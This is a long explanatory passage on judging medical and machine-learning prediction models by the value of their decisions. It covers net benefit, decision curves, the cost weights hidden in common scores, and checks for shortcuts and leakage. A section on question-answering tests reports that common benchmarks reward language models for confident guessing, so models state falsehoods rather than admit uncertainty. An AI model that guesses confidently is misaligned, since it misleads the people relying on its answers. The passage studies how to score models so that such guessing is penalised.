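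The researchers therefore combined two fine-tuned versions of each model. One checked for missing costs and passed complete cases to the other, which reasoned in writing and made the decision. This combination gave the best overall results for five of the six models, with 88–99% of cases entirely correct. For decisions as simple as these, an organisation could also avoid the problem by asking the model only for a probability, without mentioning the costs, and applying the threshold formula in ordinary software. The software can stop if a cost is missing.

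## Measuring a model by the value of its decisions

Once a hospital has set a threshold, it can use the same cost ratio to score the decisions a model leads to and judge whether the model does more good than a rival model or no model at all. The usual score is net benefit, a rescaled version of the profit that Peirce calculated for Finley's forecasts.

### Net benefit

Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted probability is at or above the threshold *t*. Among *n* patients, this produces *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives. Net benefit at that threshold is

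*TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The last factor, the odds of the threshold, equals *cFP*/*cFN* and converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 5% the factor is 1/19, because a hospital that treats at 5% accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025), a lead of 0.01 for one model over another is worth one more true positive per 100 patients, or (1 − *t*)/*t* fewer false positives per 100, which is 19 at a 5% threshold.

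Consider two yes-or-no tests for a disease, each given to the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Doctors treat everyone who tests positive.

| | Ill and treated | Well and treated | Ill and untreated | Well and untreated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 90 | 300 | 10 | 600 | 69% |
| Test B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 840 | 90% |
| Treat all | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 90% |

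Test B is far more accurate than test A, but no more accurate than treating no one. Comparing them by net benefit gives a different result, which depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Test A | Test B | Treat all | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 11.1% | 0.053 | 0.053 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.015 | 0.045 | −0.125 | 0 |
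| 60% | −0.360 | −0.030 | −1.250 | 0 |

Test A finds 30 more ill people than test B but leads to 240 more unnecessary treatments, or 8 for each extra ill person found. A is better if the hospital would accept more than 8 unnecessary treatments to find one more ill person, which means a treatment threshold below 1/9, or 11.1%. At a threshold of 5%, A's net benefit is 0.017 higher than B's, equivalent to finding about 17 more ill people per 1,000 tested with no additional unnecessary treatments.

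### Reading a decision curve

A *decision curve* is a graph of net benefit against the threshold. Vickers and Elkin introduced it to medicine in 2006. For a model that gives probabilities, the analyst draws it as follows:

1. Pick a threshold on the horizontal axis.
2. Count the true and false positives that would result from acting at that threshold.
3. Calculate net benefit, using the odds of the same threshold.
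4. Repeat for every threshold that a reasonable decision-maker might choose.

The graph usually includes two reference lines. "Treat no one" is a flat line at zero. "Treat all" starts at the base rate on the left and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate, here 10%. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both lines. In the example, the best policy is to treat everyone at thresholds below 1.6%, use test A between 1.6% and 11.1%, use test B between 11.1% and 50%, and treat no one above 50%.

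Test A on its own beats both reference lines at thresholds between 1.6% and 23%. These limits are the shares of people who are ill after a negative result (10 of 610) and after a positive one (90 of 390). Outside that range, doctors should do the same thing whatever the result, so they gain nothing by testing.

A decision curve applies each threshold directly to a model's predicted probabilities, so poor calibration lowers it. For instance, dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged but reduce its net benefit at a 5% threshold to zero, because no woman would reach the threshold. Millard and colleagues suggest drawing a second curve that shows the highest net benefit any cut-off on the model's scores could achieve at each cost ratio. If the gap between the curves is wide, developers could increase net benefit a lot by correcting the probabilities, without building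 a new model.

Computer scientists developed a similar graph, the *cost curve*, which shows losses instead of gains. One version fixes the sum of the two error costs at 1, so that a false positive costs *t* and a false negative costs 1 − *t*. The average loss per patient is then

loss = *t* × *FP*/*n* + (1 − *t*) × *FN*/*n*,

where *FN* is the number of false negatives. Net benefit equals the base rate minus loss/(1 − *t*). At 5%, the loss is 0.025 for test A and 0.041 for test B. At any single threshold, the model with the higher net benefit always has the lower loss, so it doesn't matter which graph a reviewer uses. The choice does matter to anyone who averages over several thresholds.

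### The costs behind the common measures

Several common measures are averages of this loss and differ only in how much weight they give each cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sets out these relationships, most of which statisticians have known for decades.

Accuracy, the simplest case, equals 1 minus twice the loss at a threshold of 50%, where both errors have equal weight. For test A, the loss at 50% is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.155, so its accuracy is 69%.

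The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. It gives every treatment threshold from 0 to 1 the same weight. If a healthy person has a predicted probability *s*, doctors treat that person unnecessarily at every threshold *t* below *s*, with a loss of *t*. These losses add up to *s*²/2. An ill person with the same prediction goes untreated at every threshold above *s*, with a loss of 1 − *t*, and these losses add up to (1 − *s*)²/2. Doubling the two totals gives *s*² and (1 − *s*)², the squared errors that the Brier score averages.

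*Log loss*, the logarithmic penalty that developers often use in training, is also a sum of losses over all thresholds, but it weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The thresholds from 0.1% to 1% together get about the same weight as those from 1% to 10%, or from 10% to 50%. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, call this weighting pathological because it rewards performance where one kind of error matters very little and a trivial policy would be good enough. The criticism is fair for most decisions, but not for the blood tests before joint surgery, where the thresholds are 1% or lower.

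Hand showed in 2009 that the AUC of a calibrated model also corresponds to an average loss, but the model's own scores determine the weights. The average uses each patient's predicted probability as a threshold in turn, so a threshold counts more if the model gives that probability to more people. In the example, a calibrated version of test A would give 39% of people a probability of 23% and the rest 1.6%, so its AUC depends on the losses at those two thresholds. Test B would give 12% of people a probability of 50% and the rest 4.5%, so its AUC depends on the losses at 50% and 4.5%. Comparing the two AUCs therefore judges the tests by different error costs, which nobody chose.

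The table applies all four measures to the calibrated versions of the tests.

| Measure | Test A | Test B | Better score | Thresholds that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 50% | 90% | 90% | Tie | Only 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.068 | B | All, equally |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.246 | B | All, especially the extremes |
| AUC | 0.783 | 0.767 | A | Each test's own probabilities |

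The two tests now have the same accuracy because, at a 50% threshold, doctors would treat nobody based on test A. If the hospital's threshold is 5%, A is clearly the better test, but someone choosing by Brier score or log loss would pick B. Someone choosing by AUC would correctly pick A, but would also pick A at a threshold of 20%, where B has three times the net benefit.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that AUC is misleading. They argue that it measures how well a model separates people with and without the event, and that nobody should expect it to reflect error costs. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC when a service has limited places but does not know in advance how many, because the service then needs a good ranking. A service that knows the number can instead count how many of the people selected have the event.

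Calibration error does not correspond to any set of costs. Its usual version, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across groups of cases with similar predictions. Suppose one of ten patients is ill. A model that gives all ten a probability of 10% has no calibration error. Another gives the ill patient 60% and the others 5%, for an average error of 8.5 percentage points. If doctors treat anyone whose predicted probability is above 20%, they treat nobody using the first model and only the ill patient using the second. Schneider and colleagues prove that no weighting of cost ratios can reproduce calibration error, because each patient's contribution to it depends on the model's predictions for other patients, while the value of a decision about that patient does not.

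### The dispute over the Brier score

Supporters of decision curves have used results like these to argue against the Brier score. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers pointed out in 2017 that the score includes thresholds no clinician would consider. Doctors might disagree about whether to biopsy at a 5% or a 20% risk, but nobody would wait for 90%. Assel and colleagues compared the Brier score with net benefit at thresholds such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and concluded that net benefit reflected clinical priorities better.

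Flores and colleagues defend the Brier score by accepting most of this criticism. They agree that averaging over all thresholds is wrong when only a few are plausible, but they see no reason to stop averaging altogether. A hospital that is unsure whether its threshold should be 5% or 20% can average the loss over that range alone. The calculation for a range from *a* to *b* is short:

1. Raise every predicted probability below *a* to *a*, and lower every one above *b* to *b*.
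2. Calculate the Brier score of these adjusted predictions.
3. Apply the same limits to a perfect set of predictions, calculate its Brier score, and subtract it.

The result is proportional to the average loss between *a* and *b*. There is a similar version of log loss.

For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the average loss is 0.046 for test A and 0.043 for test B, so B is better. Narrowing the range to between 5% and 15% changes the losses to 0.039 for A and 0.042 for B, so A is better. Using the bounded score therefore still requires an argument about costs, because when two curves cross, the choice of range can decide which test scores better. Checking the decision curve first is sensible, since no average is needed if one model is better at every plausible threshold.

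Flores and colleagues tested the bounded scores on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but sources differ on whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had modified the training of one XGBoost version to focus on the 2% threshold.

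| | Logistic regression with breast density | XGBoost | XGBoost modified for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66–3% only | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss over all thresholds, but the best score in the range of thresholds that matters for the drug. A developer who selected models by the ordinary measures would have discarded it. The result also qualifies the advice to train without cost weights, since a model trained to suit the threshold did better near it here. The result comes from one dataset, and all four models rank patients poorly, so it is a reason to test both approaches rather than a general rule.

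Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons of Assel and colleagues and found that the bounded Brier score ranked models in much the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold. The two groups now agree on what to do when the threshold is known and on ignoring implausible thresholds, but they still disagree on how to combine the results when patients have different thresholds.

### Averaging over patients with different thresholds

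Averaging net benefit over a range of thresholds can favour a different test from averaging the loss. Suppose patients' thresholds are spread evenly between 1% and 21%. Test A then has a slightly lower average loss than test B (0.0419 against 0.0422), but test B has a higher average net benefit (0.0523 against 0.0515).

A threshold fixes only the ratio of the two costs. A patient may have a high threshold because treatment has severe side effects or because it would do little good. Net benefit gives every true positive a value of 1, so averaging it means assuming that all patients benefit equally from necessary treatment and differ only in the harm of unnecessary treatment. The loss fixes the sum of the two costs, so a higher threshold means both more harm and less benefit. Millard and colleagues conclude that neither assumption holds in general. In prostate cancer screening, for example,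 older men face more complications from a biopsy and have fewer years of life to gain, which is closer to the assumption behind the loss, but the two changes need not be equal in size.

Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, show why the size of the costs matters as well as their ratio. They imagine a population in which treatment does little good or harm to one half, where the right threshold is 10%, and is a matter of life and death for the other, where the right threshold is 11%. A plain average would give the model's performance in each half equal weight, although almost all the potential benefit and harm is in the second.

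Their solution is to weight each threshold by

1 / (1/benefit + 1/harm),

where "benefit" is the gain from a necessary treatment and "harm" the loss from an unnecessary one. The smaller of the two largely determines the result. If unnecessary treatment costs 0.1 years of healthy life, the weight is 0.098 when necessary treatment adds 5 years and 0.099 when it adds 15. If unnecessary treatment costs a whole year, the weight for a benefit of 5 years rises to 0.83. This makes sense because when treatment is almost harmless, doctors can treat nearly everyone, and an accurate prediction is worth little.

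Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested this *continuous net benefit* on four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease, using data from the Framingham Heart Study. They asked a clinician which levels of risk lead doctors to recommend lifestyle changes or closer monitoring, and gave the most weight to thresholds just below 10%. The full model scored the equivalent of 8.3 true positives per 100 people. A version that showed doctors only whether each patient's risk was above or below 10% scored 8.2, and a model with fewer inputs scored 7.3. An unweighted average of net benefit between 5% and 10% ranked the four methods in the same order. Weighting the thresholds therefore changed little here, as expected when the same model is best at nearly every threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues advise against the measure when nobody can estimate the weights, and recommend it only as an addition to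 the decision curve.

Schneider and colleagues propose something similar for machine learning researchers who compare methods before anyone has a particular decision in mind. These researchers would state which error costs they consider likely and average over those, instead of accepting the weights built into log loss or the Brier score.

### What researchers report

Few researchers choose a measure this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. More than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions at these two conferences reported it. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC was the most common. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, log loss or a similar measure. Some of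 the surveyed papers compare general methods without involving a particular decision, so the survey does not show how often a poor measure led to a worse decision.

Guidance in medicine is stricter. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be *proper*, meaning that no model has a better expected score than one that gives the true probabilities. It should also have a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance alone or measuring the value of decisions while correctly accounting for error costs. In the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only the F1 score meets neither.

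Accuracy is an improper measure, meaning it can score a wrong model above a correct one. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 5%, and everyone in a group has a true risk of 10%. A model that correctly predicts 10% leads doctors to treat them all, but only 10% of its classifications are right. Accuracy rises to 90% if the model wrongly predicts 1%, although doctors then treat no one. The review found that every measure based on classifying patients as high or low risk has this flaw, unless the threshold is 50% or the base rate.

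The F1 score is

2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

It counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, and leaves out healthy people whom doctors correctly left alone. Test A scores 0.37 and test B 0.55, whatever the hospital's threshold. Van Calster and colleagues also object to the common requirement that a test find at least 90% of cases. Only test A meets that standard, but test B is better for any hospital with a threshold above 11.1%.

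The review recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration graph, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a graph of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event. Vickers, one of the review's authors, co-invented decision curves, but the case for including net benefit follows from the threshold formula rather than from his recommendation.

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026), a review of heart surgery, shows what happens when researchers report only part of this list. It examines why surgeons still use older risk scores when newer machine learning models have higher AUCs. In the largest study it describes, of 227,087 UK patients, the best new models had an AUC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for the established EuroSCORE II. Calibration was no better, and the study described the gain in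 clinical usefulness as modest.

Magouliotis and colleagues tabulate six studies of such models. All six report AUC, but only two report calibration, two report a decision curve, and one reports a test at outside hospitals. In one of the six, ordinary logistic regression had the highest AUC. The reviewers chose these studies to illustrate the range of work in the field, so the counts don't estimate how common each practice is. A surgeon might hesitate over such models because an increase of 0.01 in AUC could improve decisions about whom to operate on or leave them unchanged, and four of the six studies provide no decision curve to help tell which.

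### What net benefit leaves out

Net benefit depends on the quality of the labels used to calculate it. If a hospital measures illness by spending, a model with a high net benefit is good at finding expensive patients, who are not necessarily the sickest. Past treatment can also make the labels misleading. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues define a true positive as someone who receives a drug and would have had a heart attack or similar event without it. In records from a hospital that already treats such people, many of them had no event because the drug prevented it, so a simple count treats them as false positives.

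The formula also omits the burden of making the prediction. Suppose test A requires a scan and test B only a few questions. At a 5% threshold, A's advantage is about 17 true positives per 1,000 people, or one for every 58 scans. If 58 scans do as much harm as one necessary treatment does good, the advantage disappears. An analyst can subtract this harm from net benefit, but someone has to estimate it first.

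Net benefit is a total over all patients, so it also doesn't show who bears the errors. Test A would score the same if all ten ill people it missed lived in one neighbourhood. A reviewer who cares about this needs to calculate net benefit separately for each group, with enough cases in each for a reliable result.

Net benefit also varies with the base rate. If the two tests kept the same error rates among ill and healthy people in a clinic where only 2% are ill, their curves would cross at a threshold of 2.2% instead of 11.1%. At a threshold of 5%, net benefit would be 0.001 for A and 0.009 for B, so this clinic should choose B, even though the first hospital should choose A. A published decision curve is therefore a poor guide for a hospital with very different patients.

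Treating everyone and treating no one may also be the wrong strategies to compare a model with. A hospital that already uses a risk score or relies on its doctors' judgement needs to know whether a new model would do better. It can add a curve for the existing score and, if it has recorded the doctors' decisions, a point or line for those. The calculation still assumes that people will act on the model's output exactly as the threshold requires, and only a trial of the model in use can check this.

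### Tests that reward guessing

The same reasoning applies to tests of how well language models answer questions. When a model's confidence is low, it can give its best guess or reply "I don't know", so answering is like treating a patient, and a wrong answer is a false positive. Most tests count only correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know" and guessing can't lower the model's score.

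*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because common tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score such a reply below a fairly good answer that contains a made-up claim. Developers choose between models partly by their scores on such tests, so they tend to select models that guess.

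Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and apply a matching penalty. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for giving it, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The average score per question is the formula for net benefit, with correct answers as true positives and wrong answers as false positives. Always saying "I don't know" corresponds to treating no one and scores zero.

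Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while a more cautious model answers only 60 of them and gets 52 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything (60 right, 40 wrong) | Cautious (52 right, 8 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 |
| 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 3 | −60 | 28 |
| 9 | −300 | −20 |

The bolder model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a quarter of a point. At a penalty of 9 points, even the cautious model would score higher by declining every question.

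Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. When the questions did not mention a penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

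Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs. Its main index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, which implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the best index score was 44 out of 100, for GPT-6 Astra, and the highest accuracy was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

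Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a question correctly. A low rate does not make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, the lowest rate the company reported was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

A user has to combine the rate with accuracy and a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, which gives 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1 point, the model scores 36. A model that guesses wrongly at a rate of 5% would match that score if it knew only about 39% of the answers. With no penalty, it would have to know 60% to match the first model.

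A single penalty is still a simplification. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a threshold during training. The model states its confidence with each answer, and a Brier score for that confidence is added to the usual reward for being correct. Because the Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, it rewards the model for reporting its confidence honestly whatever the eventual use. An application can then apply its own threshold, such as 50% for a quiz and 99% for the weight limit of a lift. In the paper's experiments, this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

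## Checking which variables the model relies on

A model can have a high net benefit because it uses a variable that a court would reject, or one that will be missing when a doctor needs the prediction. Net benefit, like accuracy, depends only on predictions and outcomes, so two models can score the same while relying on different variables. A reviewer has to check separately which variables the model relies on and whether each is an acceptable basis for the decision.

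### Why a variable may be unacceptable

The reasons for objecting to a variable matter because they have different consequences once people use the model.

| Objection | Example | Consequence in use |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids it | A lender's model uses race | Predictions may stay accurate, but the lender breaks the law |
| It is unfair to hold it against the person | A bail model uses the arrests of a defendant's brother | Predictions may stay accurate, but the defendant suffers for someone else's conduct |
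| It reflects a quirk of the data | An X-ray model uses the lettering that one hospital prints on its images | The model fails where the lettering means nothing |
| It comes too late | A model of hospital deaths uses codes that clerks finalise after discharge | The input is missing when the doctor needs the prediction |
| People can change it at will | A credit model uses the share of a credit limit that someone has spent | The input predicts less as people learn to change it |

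Any of these variables can raise accuracy on test data. A brother's arrests may really predict a defendant's, but accuracy does not measure whether it is right to use them. Lettering helps because developers usually draw the training and test sets from the same records, so both contain the same quirk. Codes finalised after discharge help because the people who enter them already know who died.

Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same. Someone who owes $2,000 on a $4,000 limit has used half of it. Doubling the limit reduces that share to a quarter, but the borrower is no better able to repay.

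### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting what the model is supposed to detect. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied shortcuts using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% in Indiana.

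A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs of patients compared to calculate that AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH, so identifying the hospital system was enough to rank them correctly. Within each system, where this cue could not help, the network's AUC was 0.805 and 0.733, so the 0.931 AUC did not measure how well the network could detect pneumonia.

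Hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so the researchers ran an experiment that varied only those rates. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital system and an overall rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
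| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gains on the training hospitals are large and follow directly from the changed pneumonia rates.

Training on data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

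Early models for detecting COVID-19 had an even easier shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach of several published models by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source, a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and X-rays of other patients from another, NIH. Any visible difference between the sources therefore identified the infected patients. The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on images from elsewhere, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

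### When each input was recorded

A reviewer can do the easiest check without access to the model. The reviewer identifies when someone will use the prediction, then checks whether each input will exist by then. Using an input that won't is a form of *leakage*, the use in training or testing of information that the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in studies that predict civil wars, complex models did no better than decades-old logistic regressions.

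Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, show how much leakage can inflate a score. They predicted deaths in hospital from the diagnostic codes of 422,534 admissions, with no blood tests, vital signs or medications. Three kinds of model had an AUC of at least 0.97, better than published models that used far more information. But hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, and the most useful ones included "brain death", "cardiac arrest" and "encounter for palliative care". Of 92 published models that predicted an event during the same hospital stay, 37 used such codes, although the database's documentation warns against it.

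Dates in the records can mislead an auditor. American hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but staff add the mark after they have assigned the codes, so it doesn't show that a code was available at admission. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the information entered the record system. Codes from earlier visits for long-term conditions are usually acceptable, since doctors already know about those conditions.

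### Retraining without the variable

A developer can also train a second model without the suspect variable and compare the two. If the scores barely differ, the variable is unnecessary, but the first model may still have relied on it. Suppose a loan model with both race and neighbourhood has an AUC of 0.80. It might keep that AUC without race and drop only to 0.79 without neighbourhood, but fall to 0.70 without either, because each can replace the other. Someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

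A large fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. Suppose a blood test reads 10 points higher in patients over 60 than in equally ill younger patients. Even if age is unrelated to the illness itself, the best model uses it to subtract those 10 points, so that equally ill people get the same prediction. Removing age would make older patients look sicker than they are, and the predictions would be less accurate. A reviewer might see that fall in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the model had treated age as a sign of disease.

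Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such a variable a *suppressor*. They show that popular measures of variable importance assign importance to suppressors, so a high score for a protected attribute does not prove that the model penalises people for it. To tell a suppressor from an attribute that the model penalises, the reviewer needs to know how the inputs and the outcome affect one another, and cannot learn this from the model alone.

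### Changing the variable and watching the output

Another test is to change the variable in a real case, keep everything else the same and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model uses the variable in that case. If it does not, the model may still use a proxy, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, which stays the same when only their recorded race is changed. The edited case may also be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the prediction then means little.

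DeGrave and colleagues applied this test to the markers that label the patient's left or right side on an X-ray. They swapped the markers between the images of an infected and an uninfected patient. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by about a million and divided the odds for the infected patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so damage to the image alone does not explain the change.

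Image generators now allow larger edits. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added a single disease to normal X-rays and tested four existing models on the edited images. In every model, predictions for other diseases changed too. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the model Ark+'s predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of this increase may have been correct, because the editing tool often added more than the researchers asked for. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images edited to show most other conditions. A reviewer who uses generated images should therefore have specialists check what else the edits changed.

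The researchers then trained a model on real and edited images. It largely stopped making these errors, and its AUC at outside hospitals improved for five of six diseases. But it tended to miss a second disease when one was already present, because the researchers had given each edited image only one.

### Predicting the variable from the other inputs

If a developer removes race or hospital from the inputs, they can train a second model to predict the removed variable from the remaining inputs. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that those inputs contain little information about the variable, although a better model might find more. A high AUC means that the remaining inputs can act as a proxy for it. In the pneumonia study, a network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images, so deleting the hospital's name from the records would not have removed that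 information from the images.

This test measures what information a model could use, but the model may not use all of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment with UNI, a model for images of tissue samples. Its internal features predicted the source hospital with an AUC of 0.948. After a researcher removed most of the hospital information, that AUC fell to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the model's ability to detect disease therefore did not depend on the hospital information.

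Developers can similarly test, before training, whether an irrelevant property predicts the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that the sharpness and contrast of images predicted COVID-19 in one public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

### Reading the model or an explanation of it

Some models are simple enough to read directly, which is how researchers found a model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Reading a model is especially useful when nobody knew in advance which variable to suspect. But a variable's coefficient depends on which other inputs the model includes, and can change sign when those inputs change. Lipton mentions vaccination and the risk of flu. Suppose vaccination halves everyone's risk, but older people have a higher risk and are more likely to get vaccinated.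 A model that leaves out age could then associate vaccination with a higher risk of flu.

| | Vaccinated | Flu among vaccinated | Not vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 10% | 200 | 20% |
| Younger people | 200 | 2% | 800 | 4% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 8.4% | 1,000 | 7.2% |

A model links vaccination to a higher risk of flu when it leaves out age and to a lower risk when it includes age. Both versions describe the data correctly, so a reviewer who deleted vaccination from the version without age because the coefficient "looked wrong" would have misunderstood the model.

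Developers often check neural networks with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether these maps help identify wrong predictions. They trained two networks on NIH images and examined 303,768 predictions from each, at NIH and at hospitals in California and Vietnam. For each prediction, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, a map focused on the chest was a slight sign of error at NIH but a sign of a correct prediction in Vietnam.

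In Vietnam, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose saliency maps focused most on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. Saliency maps are therefore a poor guide to whether an individual prediction is right. They can still help researchers choose what to test. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find the side markers, then swapped the markers to confirm the effect.

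Newer methods identify the recognisable concepts a model relies on instead of highlighting areas of the image. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applied one such method to a model that handles both text and images. The model relied heavily on pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and these show that a doctor already suspected illness.

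### Testing where the association is broken

The most direct evidence comes from testing the model on cases where the suspect cue no longer predicts the outcome. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain. A model that only detects drains would be useless in an emergency department, where patients haven't had one inserted yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The drain may not explain the whole gap, since untreated cases could also be harder to see.

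Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, when they trained a simple classifier on features from MedCLIP, a medical model of images and text. Other signs suggested that the classifier used drains. But this kind of test depends on accurate drain labels, and when the researchers looked closely at five images, they found drains in three that a computer had labelled as having none.

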